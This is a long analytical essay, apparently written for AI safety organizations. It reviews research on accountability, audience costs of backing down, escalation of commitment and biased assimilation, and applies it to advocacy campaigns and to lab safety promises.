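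When staff have talked themselves into a position, a manager could ask each of them to write the best case against it. If writing arguments shifts attitudes even when people didn't choose to write them, this should weaken their attachment to the position, though probably only slightly. The exercise would do little for people with hidden doubts, who already know the objections and need a safe way to raise them. Having everyone note their view privately before a discussion might help. An erasable note may be better than a signed one, because in the line experiment it made people less likely to follow the majority while leaving them freer to change their first answer.

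Neither remedy would do much about recruitment, because staff who already agreed when they joined have no doubts to hide. The group would need to hire or consult people who disagree. Donors present the same problem, which is probably harder to fix. A group that raises money to win a ban has to disappoint its donors if it decides a ban won't work, whereas one that raises money to reduce the risk of extinction can switch methods and still do what its donors paid for.

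### Can a public position help a group learn?

The opposing view is that others can correct a position only if someone has stated it. Critics can examine a published claim and may notice mistakes that a like-minded staff would miss.

Publishing a position can make its mistakes more likely to be found, but whether this outweighs the harm depends on how much publishing reduces the group's willingness to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistake in an unpublished position has a 20% chance of being found, and that the group corrects 80% of the mistakes that are found. It then corrects 16% of all its mistakes. If publishing raises the chance of discovery to 60% but halves the correction rate to 40%, the group corrects 24%. Publishing does harm in this example only if the group corrects fewer than about 27% of the mistakes that are found.

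People are much more likely to discover that a claim is wrong if it is precise. Martin's prophecy was public and named a date, so everyone could see that it had failed, and according to Kelly the group soon abandoned it. Martin kept her vaguer belief in messages from space. Within two years she told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, which made her next prediction much harder to disprove.

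An AI safety group that publicly predicts 50 lawmakers will back a bill by December will find out whether it was right, unlike one that says only that public pressure will work eventually. People tend to join a group for broad claims like the latter, so the positions that would be most painful to give up may be the ones that evidence is least likely to challenge.

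## When does having to answer to others make people update, and when does it harden them?

A group that publishes a claim will eventually have to defend it. Whether this helps the group learn seems to depend a lot on timing. Pre-decisional accountability means knowing, before forming a view, that one will have to explain it to others. Post-decisional accountability means having to explain a choice already made. A campaign director has the benefit of pre-decisional accountability if she knows, while choosing a strategy, that outside experts will question her about it. If they turn up only after the strategy has failed, her accountability is post-decisional, and she has to defend a decision she has already made.

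### Thinking before taking a stand

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to be anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them heard that this person was liberal, some heard that the person was conservative, and some heard nothing about the person's views. Within each group, some people wrote down their thoughts on the issues before marking their positions on scales, and others marked their positions first.

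Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. One participant who scored 1 called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone had trouble understanding this. Another scored 3 for being torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person. A third, who scored 5, explained why victims and criminals would see the matter differently, then supported the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain.

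| Whom participants expected to face | Wrote thoughts before taking a stand | Wrote thoughts after taking a stand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to face a stranger with unknown views showed the most complex thinking of any group if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand. They tried to anticipate objections, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. If they had already taken a stand, expecting to face the stranger made their thinking simpler than that of people who had nobody to face. They focused on justifying their position, which is known as bolstering.

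Taking a stand in private did not make people's thinking less complex (top row). But it may have had some effect, because anonymous participants, most of whom leaned liberal, listed more liberal thoughts after taking a stand (2.26 on average) than before (1.75). This fits reasonably well with Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people stuck to answers they had written on a sheet nobody would collect.

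The differences are small in absolute terms. Even the best group averaged only 2, below the level at which someone clearly sets out two sides. The experiment also measured how complex people's thinking was, which isn't the same as whether they updated, since nobody received new evidence. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they took a stand, so the experiment compares thinking before committing with committing before thinking, rather than early with late warning. An organization could know all year that it must answer to its board and still harden if it announces a position before it has thought the question through.

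An earlier study by Tetlock, in which people judged a murder case, tests early warning more directly. People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Accountability removed this bias, but Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, reports that it did so only for people who knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. The others had presumably already interpreted the later evidence to fit their first impression by the time they were told, and thinking harder could not undo that.

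### What kind of audience helps

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be interested in how people reached their judgement, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

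Early notice matters because someone with no position to protect loses nothing by discovering a good objection. It also matters that the audience's views are unknown, because people who know them can just agree. In the 1989 experiment, participants who wrote their thoughts first moved towards the views of the person they expected to meet. On a scale where 7 was most liberal, they averaged 5.49 when expecting a liberal, 4.37 when expecting a conservative and 4.80 when anonymous. Tetlock told Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that some people return to their old opinion once the audience has gone, so this kind of agreement may not be a lasting change of mind.

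People have less reason to check their reasoning when their audience is uninformed, because it can't tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. If the audience wants something other than accuracy, people will try to provide that instead. Forecasters rewarded for funny explanations, for instance, would try to be funny. When an audience asks how people reach their conclusions, they have a reason to examine their evidence while they can still act on what they find. An audience that asks only about results doesn't help people get good ones, and after a bad result they can only prepare an excuse. Finally, people who think an audience has no right to influence them may assert their views more strongly or stop engaging.

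Few audiences meet all these conditions, and Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Fox and Staw's insecure administrators knew their audience had doubts and were already responsible for a failing policy.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Lerner and Tetlock's preference for holding people accountable for process rather than outcomes rests mostly on short laboratory studies. Simonson and Staw (1992), for example, reported that answering for outcomes made people more attached to sunk costs. But a single session gives people no chance to learn from their results. For *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range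 missile before June 2015, and revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

Everyone in the main experiment received the same training in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned people to answer for outcomes, process or both. Those who answered for outcomes were judged only on accuracy. Those who answered for process got half their score from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. They got the other half from other forecasters' ratings of how useful their written reasoning was. The hybrid group, which answered for both, was scored equally on accuracy and process.

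| What forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast (0 is perfect, 2 is worst) | Readings of their explanations that led a reader to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The error measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives probability *p* to the answer that turns out to be right scores 2(1 − *p*)². Someone who always gave the right answer about 63% would score 0.28, and someone who always gave it about 59% would score 0.33, which is a modest difference. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, which suggests that its members were learning more from their results.

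Process accountability made people better at explaining their reasoning. Readers were more likely to revise a forecast after reading an explanation from the process group, though the revisions improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group wrote the explanation. The hybrid group did nearly as well as the best group on both measures, so an organization may be able to help its staff both be accurate and teach each other.

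People who were not held accountable had a much larger error, 0.41. This comparison is weaker evidence because Chang and colleagues recruited that group separately and gave it no feedback, and they acknowledge that the groups were not well matched.

Outcome accountability probably worked better in the tournament because the questions had clear answers and forecasters received about three accuracy scores a month. An AI safety group could likewise hold staff accountable for the accuracy of their predictions about signatures or votes, but not for the claim that its campaign reduces extinction risk. For that claim, it can only ask how staff reached their view and whether they considered the alternatives.

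People can also learn to game either system. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, and who shifted the timing of shipments to make sure they did. Forecasters can claim that they were right in substance and merely "off on timing", an excuse always available to someone who predicts dangerous AI. Such excuses are sometimes valid. If a group's warning leads governments to prevent a disaster, the prediction will look wrong. Process reviews can instead turn into paperwork that people complete to keep critics away.

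### When accountability makes judgement worse

Accountability can worsen people's judgment even when they know from the start that they will have to answer to a stranger whose views they don't know. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) asked students to predict another student's grades. Some learned only that he studied for 3 hours a week, or for 31. Others also read facts that a separate set of students had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as how often he played tennis and whether he called himself cheerful. These facts should not have changed the predictions, but they moved them towards the average, and did so more strongly among students who expected to justify their answers.

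Accountable students also responded more to relevant extra information, so caution alone doesn't explain this. They used more of all the information without getting better at telling which of it mattered. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* likewise notes that accountability has reduced bias only where the bias came from overlooking relevant information or from not paying attention to how one was deciding. An AI safety group that has to explain its strategy might therefore collect every polite email and press mention and give them all some weight.

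Professionals also care about the approval of their colleagues and bosses. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) studied staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. Participants judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Accountability made research and account staff rely more on the data and creative staff rely on it less. Each group favored the way of deciding that its own department respected. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

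The same could easily happen in a safety organization with both researchers and campaigners. If the director asks everyone to justify their view of a disappointing campaign, the researchers may cite polling and the campaigners their impression of how audiences reacted, and both may leave the meeting more certain of their views.

Accountability sometimes helps outside the laboratory. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports an experiment in which it improved professional regulators' recall of conflicting information and kept them from giving too much weight to what they had read last. Tetlock co-wrote most of the work this section relies on, including the 1999 review and the tournament study, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

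### A donor, a forum and a regulator

The table applies the 1999 conditions to three audiences that AI safety organizations often answer to. The entries are judgements, because none of these studies tested such audiences, and a particular donor or regulator could well differ.

| Condition | Donor who shares the thesis | Public forum | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before the decision | For a new plan, but not at renewal | Only if the group posts a draft | If approval comes before release |
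| Views unknown | No | Partly | Partly |
| Well informed | Often | Varies by reader | Often less than the laboratory |
| Cares about accuracy | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Interested in process | Varies | Often | Usually |
| Legitimate reason to ask | Yes | Weak | Yes |

A donor who already wants a ban on superintelligence can reasonably ask how a campaign for one is going, but staff know which answer the donor hopes for, and by the time they apply for renewal they have a year's work to defend. Participants in the 1989 experiment were mostly liberal, and the simplest thinking came from people who had taken a stand and expected to meet a liberal. The gap between them and the next group is small and may be chance, but it is consistent with the idea that a friendly audience gives people little to prepare for. A donor could help by asking for the arguments on both sides before the group settles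 on a plan, and withholding its own opinion until it has read them.

Public forums such as LessWrong, where many people discuss AI safety, have more varied readers, and some of them will ask how a group knows what it claims. But organizations tend to post a strategy once it is finished, when criticism is most likely to make them bolster their position. A group may also feel that an anonymous commenter has no standing to demand an explanation. Posting a draft for comment would fix the timing. It would do less to make commenters seem legitimate, although a group can't so easily dismiss people whose comments it asked for.

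A regulator that reviews an AI model before release has legal authority and will usually want to see how the laboratory tested it. But the laboratory will often know far more about the model, so a plausible explanation may be enough to satisfy the regulator. The laboratory may also have spent heavily on training already, so it would have a large commitment to the model before the review begins. An investigation after an accident comes even later, and the threat of a penalty gives staff a strong reason to defend what they did.

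A regulator may find it hard to meet the condition that the audience's views be unknown, because companies can reasonably expect to know the rules in advance. If the rules specify exactly which tests are enough, a company can aim at those tests and stop thinking. The regulator could instead publish the standard of evidence it expects without saying what it would conclude about a particular model.

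Many organizations have to answer to several audiences at once. Green and colleagues (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied how people respond when those audiences want different things. People might look for a complex compromise, or they might pass the decision to someone else, put it off or leave the situation. A campaign whose donors want a ban and whose expert critics doubt it would work could therefore think harder about the objections, or postpone the question until after the next funding round.

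## What does it cost to back down in public, and what is that cost good for?

A campaign director who privately concludes that a ban on superintelligence wouldn't work has to decide whether to say so. If she does, donors might leave, allies might stop relying on her, and lawmakers might take her next request less seriously. These audience costs make it harder to change course, but political scientists became interested in them because a promise or threat is easier to believe if dropping it would hurt the person who made it.

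### Why a threat needs a price

A government that would never fight over a border has as much reason to threaten war as one that would, so its opponent learns little from the threat alone. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that audience costs help to solve this problem. In his model of a crisis, each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on.

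Suppose, using invented numbers, that any leader who gives up the border loses 3. A determined leader would lose 2 in a war and a reluctant one would lose 6, so only the determined leader would rather fight than give way. If leaders lose nothing by making threats, both will make them. Now suppose voters punish any leader who threatens and then gives way, adding 2 to his loss. The reluctant leader would still back down if challenged, because he would lose 5 instead of 6, but bluffing is now risky, so he will do it less often and his opponent can take any threat more seriously. If the punishment is 4 instead, he would lose 7 by backing down, so making the threat would leave him willing to fight when he wasn't before.

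Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships. But both leaders may commit themselves before either realizes the other has, and end up in a war over something neither would have fought for at the start.

An AI laboratory has a similar problem when it promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready. Rivals and governments have little reason to rely on the promise if the laboratory could break it without consequences. An advocacy group may also gain from appearing unwilling to compromise, because lawmakers who think it will accept a weaker bill have a reason to offer one.

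### How much approval leaders lose

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid making empty threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments inside opinion surveys. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for a president who made a threat and then backed down than for one who stayed out from the start. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens, who probably resemble the supporters of an AI safety group more than the average voter does.

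Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), asked whether people also punish leaders who say they will stay out of a conflict and then enter it. They gave 2,226 Americans, recruited online, a story in which one country invades another. The president either threatened to send troops or said the United States would stay out, and then either sent troops or didn't. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information about the national interest, and that military experts agreed with the change. There were six groups of about 370 people each.

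| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| "We will send troops" | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| "We will send troops" | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who threatened to send troops and then backed out scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out all along. A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops scored 12 points lower than one who sent them as threatened.

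When he cited new information, the president who broke the promise to stay out did about as well as the one who had been consistent, and the president who backed out of a threat did 14 points better. Levy and colleagues took the idea of testing new information from an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in which 39% approved of a president who backed down after citing new information and 33% approved of one who never got involved. That difference was not statistically significant. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) found that justifying a retreat as in America's interest reduced the penalty for both Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

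The 14 points are probably not a reward for changing one's mind, though they should still encourage an organization that wants to change course. People who read about the president who backed out also learned that experts thought intervention was a bad idea. People who read about the president who stayed out all along didn't learn this, and might have approved of that president more if they had. A follow-up survey tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty by itself, the intelligence slightly more, so a group that can't point to an expert consensus may still benefit from showing its evidence.

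Approval can also recover more fully than trust. When the president broke the promise to stay out, the share of respondents who thought him incompetent rose by only 8 points, but the share who thought other countries would doubt future American promises rose by more than 30. New information brought his approval back to normal but only modestly restored the credibility of his promises. Similarly, if a laboratory drops a safety commitment for good reasons, its customers and staff may accept the decision, but its rivals may still discount its later promises.

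### Do audiences punish inconsistency, or failure?

Later work has cast doubt on the idea that people dislike inconsistency for its own sake. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication not peer reviewed when it appeared, repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment in 2021. It again found a penalty for backing out of a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. Levy and colleagues had already suggested that many people hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", in which case they wouldn't see a later intervention as a broken promise.

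Perhaps audiences mainly care about whether a leader is competent. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, describes experiments he ran with Nicholas Sambanis. In one, Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, which is hard to explain if voters punish leaders for damaging their own country's reputation. In another, the researchers told respondents whether the president's advisers expected an intervention to succeed, so that respondents did not have to guess why he had stayed out or backed down. Nomikos reports that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. He thinks earlier experiments mostly measured the effect of perceived incompetence and mistook it for the effect of inconsistency.

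In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats so clear that they could not back down. Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public had favoured a hard line before the leader spoke.

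Any organization that has made a commitment could use their list of ways to escape it. A leader can claim that the opponent's action isn't the kind the threat covered, that a concession elsewhere has removed the need to act, that a token gesture already fulfilled the threat, or that the response will come later by other means.

Snyder and Borghard acknowledge a weakness in the historical evidence. If audience costs are large, leaders will avoid situations in which they would incur them, and historians will find few examples. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* addresses this problem by fitting a statistical model to monthly records of disputes between 1993 and 2007. It finds that audience costs encourage a country to stand firm in 78% of the pairings of one country against another. This supports Fearon, but only as far as one accepts the model, which infers the costs from how countries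 behaved.

Many surveys have found a penalty for backing out of a threat, so it is probably real, at least when the survey draws attention to the inconsistency. It is much less clear why people impose it. If they are punishing inconsistency, an organization can protect itself by never changing its position. If they are punishing incompetence, sticking with a failing campaign only postpones the penalty, and the organization would do better to say at the outset that it isn't sure the campaign will work. A bad result then won't make it look foolish, because it had allowed for one.

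### Changing a moral position

Presidents in these experiments mostly talked about troops and national interests, while people who campaign against superintelligence often make a moral argument, something like "it is wrong to gamble with everyone's lives". Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, studied how audiences judge leaders who change their minds after taking a moral or pragmatic stance on an issue such as the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Audiences tended to see leaders who gave up a moral position as hypocritical rather than courageous, because they regarded a moral stance as a stronger commitment that a leader shouldn't break.

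According to a University of Utah press release, leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring and persuasive at first, but look worse than pragmatic leaders if they later change their minds. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that most research on leadership had found only benefits in taking moral positions. For a young advocacy group, moral language would therefore help attract staff and donors in the first year, and would hurt the group's reputation only if it later had to tell them it was wrong.

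Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that these studies leave out details people normally use to tell a sincere change of mind from pandering. Anyone who hears only that a politician used to oppose same-sex marriage and now supports it may reasonably suspect the politician of following the polls. Supporters of a small organization usually know more. They may have read its reasoning, and they can see whether the new position costs it money or brings money in.

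Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022), in *Staying the Course*, found that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment to a failing course. This trust may be reasonable, since someone who sticks with a bad investment may also stick with a partner or a promise. But it means a director who persists with a campaign after a bad result may please her supporters whether or not the campaign works.

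Just as a group can raise money for a goal rather than a method, it could reserve its moral language for the goal. If it called preventing extinction a duty and a ban a practical means to that end, giving up on the ban would change only a pragmatic position. This is a guess based on the contrast that Kreps and colleagues found, and supporters who joined to win a ban might not accept the distinction.

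### What an audience cost does to a trial

In the earlier example, a trial was worth 1.4 to a group that would stop after a bad result, because half the groups got a bad result and each of those avoided an expected loss of 2.8 by stopping.

Now suppose that stopping also costs the group *a* in lost support. After a bad result, stopping improves its position by 2.8 − *a* rather than 2.8. A bad result comes up half the time, so the trial is worth

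0.5 × (2.8 − *a*) = 1.4 − *a*/2

The trial is worth 0.9 if *a* is 1 and 0.4 if *a* is 2. Once *a* reaches 2.8, the trial is worth nothing, because the group would continue whatever the trial found. This can happen even if nobody in the group is biased, since its members could read the result perfectly and still be right, from the group's point of view, to continue.

The group's best choice may still be bad for its cause. Suppose *a* is 3, but 2 of that is money that would move to another group doing equally good work. The cause then loses only 1 if the campaign stops and 2.8 if it continues. The group continues because it would lose 3 by stopping and 2.8 by continuing, and this leaves the cause worse off by 1.8. If the donors would instead give up on AI safety, the cause would lose the full 3 and continuing would be the better choice. A director who says that stopping would damage the movement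 may have a good argument, but she should be able to say where the donors would go.

The group also has to decide using its estimate of *a*, which may be wrong. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign leader had threatened a US military base and then done nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval among his own people to be 28.6 points lower than if he had made no threat. Experiments that asked people for their own reaction found drops of 16 and 22 points. The scenarios differ too much for a close comparison, but people who fear a backlash may well tend to overestimate it. In the example, a group that expects an *a* of 3 when the true figure is 1 would wrongly conclude that a pilot was pointless.

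A group can learn more about *a* with fairly little effort by asking its main donors, before the pilot begins, whether they would keep funding the group if it stopped after a failed pilot. Asking may also reduce the cost of stopping, because a donor who has said yes knows that stopping was always possible and would find it awkward to treat it as a betrayal.

### Promises that are hard to keep later

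Audience costs discourage learning, but an organization is sometimes better off with them because what it wants to promise now is not what it will want to do later. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

Suppose a laboratory promises to delay any model that lacks certain safeguards. If a rival believes the promise, it will adopt the same policy now, which is worth 6 to the laboratory. The laboratory will lose 2 by delaying the model when it is ready, so it would gain 4 overall. But by then the rival has already acted, and the laboratory could save 2 by releasing the model anyway. The rival can foresee this, so it doesn't believe the promise and the laboratory gets nothing. If the laboratory would lose more than 2 in trust by breaking the promise, the rival has a reason to believe it. The laboratory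 therefore benefits now from a penalty that will restrict it later.

Now suppose that in one case out of five the delay would do serious harm, a loss of 30 rather than 2, perhaps because the model is urgently needed to repair software that criminals are attacking. A completely rigid promise would force the laboratory to accept that loss. An escape clause, a stated condition under which someone may set a commitment aside, would let it release the model. The clause makes the promise less reliable, so assume that the rival's response is worth only 80% as much, or 4.8. Assume also that the laboratory loses 5 when it uses the clause, because it has to explain itself and some people won't believe it.

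| | Ordinary case (80%) | Emergency (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rigid promise | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 30 = −24 | −1.6 |
| Promise with escape clause | 4.8 − 2 = 2.8 | 4.8 − 5 = −0.2 | 2.2 |

The escape clause does best here because the cost of using it falls between 2 and 30, which is high enough to stop the laboratory from using it whenever a delay is inconvenient but low enough to allow its use in an emergency. If outsiders could check that an emergency was real and forgave the laboratory completely, the promise would be worth even more (3.2).

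An emergency clause is much worse if the laboratory can use it without penalty and only the laboratory can judge whether there is an emergency. The laboratory could declare an emergency every time, the rival would expect it to, and the promise would be worth no more than making no promise. So when nobody outside can check, a rigid promise may be better, provided emergencies are rare. If they came up one time in fifty, the rigid promise in this example would be worth about 3.4.

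An emergency could be a cyberattack, but it could equally be the discovery that the promised safeguard doesn't work or that a different one works better. A well-designed escape clause would let the laboratory act on what it has learned without making its other promises worthless. For example, the clause could require the laboratory to publish its evidence or get an outside reviewer's agreement.

The survey results suggest that audiences already treat new information as a sort of unwritten exception to a leader's promises. But respondents had no reason to doubt that the president had received new information, because the survey told them so. A donor or regulator has to decide whether to believe an organization that says it has learned something, and any organization that wants to escape a promise has a reason to make that claim. If audiences accepted the claim without checking it, organizations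 could change course without penalty, and promises would lose much of their force.

### From presidents to AI safety organizations

Laboratories and charities don't face elections as presidents do, but that may matter less than it seems. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) argued that leaders who don't depend on voters can still face audience costs if, among other conditions, groups at home disapprove of backing down and are able and willing to coordinate to punish the leader. The risk of punishment makes the leader's threats more believable only if outsiders can see it. Takei and colleagues found that respondents expected about the same penalty for a dictator as for an elected leader.

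Staff at an AI safety organization could meet these conditions fairly well. They know what their employer promised, they talk to one another, and researchers with scarce skills can leave for a competitor. But if their contracts stop them from speaking publicly, outsiders may not know that staff can hold their employer to a promise.

Donors need little coordination to punish a charity, since one large funder may pay for most of its work. A commercial laboratory depends more on investors and customers, many of whom might be pleased if it dropped a costly safety promise. The same reversal could therefore ruin a charity but help a company raise money.

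Donors to advocacy groups also resemble the hawkish publics that Snyder and Borghard describe, because they wanted the hard line before the group took it. A group whose funders chose it for its support of a ban would probably lose much of their support if it abandoned the ban, even if none of them cared about consistency. Citing new evidence may help the group less than it helped the president, because his audience mostly had no strong feelings about an imaginary invasion. Reactions are likely to differ even within one organization. London Business School's *When leaders change their minds* notes that some followers find a leader's inconsistency understandable while others condemn it as hypocrisy.

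Rivals are in the position of the opponent in Fearon's model. They don't vote for the laboratory or fund it, but its promise is useful only if it affects what they do. They can also have a more direct reason than a foreign government to welcome a broken promise, since it gives them an excuse to break their own.

Regulators can be both opponent and audience. A laboratory may publish a safety policy partly to persuade them that legislation is unnecessary, and if it breaks a promise in that policy, they can respond by writing the promise into law. This penalty is more serious than a fall in approval, but regulators can impose it only if they have the power to do so and notice that the laboratory has backed down.

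Backing down is easier to notice if the promise was precise, which gives organizations a reason to be vague. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders usually kept their threats ambiguous about when, where and how they would respond. An AI safety group that fears audience costs can do the same by promising to "take appropriate action" if a campaign disappoints. It will never have to back down from that promise in public, but the promise will be as hard to learn from as a vague prediction.

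## Why can a mixed result leave both sides more certain?

A pilot campaign might produce sympathetic newspaper articles but few signatures from lawmakers. Staff who wanted the campaign can point to the articles, while staff who doubted it can point to the lack of signatures. Both groups may read the same report and leave the review meeting more confident in their view. AI safety campaigners have drawn opposite lessons from the same real campaigns, and psychologists have studied this kind of disagreement since the 1970s.

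### Two studies of the death penalty

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 Stanford students from 151 who had answered a survey. Half firmly supported the death penalty and half firmly opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

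Students first saw only a study's finding and rated from −8 to +8 how much it had changed their attitude. They then read about its methods, along with criticisms and replies, judged how well the researchers had conducted it, and rated their attitude change again.

Supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 on average, and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept welcome evidence easily and find fault with unwelcome evidence. The table shows how far students said their attitudes had moved. Positive numbers mean a move towards supporting the death penalty.

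| What students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finding that it deters murder | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Only the finding that it doesn't | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full account of the study that found it does | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full account of the study that found it doesn't | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When students knew only a study's finding, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved in the direction of the evidence, but they moved apart after reading the details. Supporters even said they were more in favour of the death penalty after reading a full account of a study that contradicted their view. Across both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points away from it.

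### Did the students really move apart?

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got very similar results. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away. But Guess and Coppock don't think either experiment shows that mixed evidence pushes people's views further apart, because everyone read the same mixture and there was no control group. People who had just thought about the death penalty for half an hour might have reported the same changes. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

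Asking people how much their views have changed is also risky, because a supporter may use the question to repeat which side she is on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and polarization in the changes they reported on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the evidence has found that people moved apart. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, however, concludes that moderate people occasionally become extreme after reading mixed evidence, and that some apparent polarization comes from neutral people settling on a moderate position.

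The bias in how people rate evidence is therefore much better established than the polarization. People can criticize a study and still shift their views toward its findings. An organization should probably worry more that a bad result will change its staff's minds too little than that it will make them more committed.

### Room for a justification

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. What they want can affect which facts they recall and which standards they apply.

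A director who wants to continue her campaign would struggle to call it a success if none of 40 lawmakers signed. If six signed, she can compare that with a past campaign that got three, or decide that a first pilot was always going to be slow. Both points may be true, so she can feel honest making them. A laboratory faces similar pressure when it has to judge whether its own model is too dangerous to release.

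This can happen because people accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinize those that don't (Edwards, 1996). Nearly every pilot has some flaws, so if the director looks for them only after bad news, she will find them only in the pilots that disappointed her. This may also be why the Stanford students split only after they read the details, since the criticisms gave them something to object to.

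### Losses with an occasional good month

If unclear results give people more room, they should stay longer in a failing project when its results are harder to interpret. *Hyteresis and Uncertainty* (Bragger, Bragger and colleagues, 1998) tested this with 155 students, who played a marketing executive at a drug company. They could invest up to $10,000 at a time in a new product, and could leave at any time but not return. The product made money for two rounds, then lost an average of $5,000 a round. Half the students saw steady losses, between $4,600 and $6,700 in all but one of the next 12 rounds. The others saw results ranging from a profit of $1,700 to a loss of $11,700.

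Students with erratic results invested $59,069 on average and stayed for 12.8 rounds, while those with steady losses invested $44,057 and stayed for 9.1. *When Success Breeds Failure* (Bragger, Hantula and colleagues, 2003) again found that people invested more, and for longer, when their results were unclear.

Better information reduced escalation. In the 1998 experiment, half the students could pay $3,000 in any round for a summary of past results and some general remarks about the market. These students invested $43,189 on average, including what they paid for the information, while those without the option invested $61,947. *The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment* reports a related experiment in which giving people a standard for judging their results also reduced escalation.

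The students weren't necessarily reading their results wishfully. They couldn't return once they had left, so there was some value in staying another round to keep the option open. But a group that badly wants to continue could easily believe it is just being patient.

### What experts say after a wrong forecast

Tetlock, who ran many of the accountability experiments, also collected forecasts from political experts. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes how they defended their theories when events went against them. The examples in the table are invented.

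| Defence | Example | When it would be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| I was almost right | A pollster predicts that the mayor will lose, and she wins by 200 votes | The pollster had called it a close race |
| I was right but early | An economist predicts that house prices will fall within two years, and after three they are still rising | The economist can explain the delay and gives a new date |
| An outside shock intervened | An analyst predicts a record year for an airline, then a volcano grounds its planes | The airline was on course for a record before the eruption |
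| It was the right mistake | A forecaster warns of a flood that never comes, and says a false alarm is better than a missed flood | The forecaster had said that the flood was unlikely but worth preparing for |

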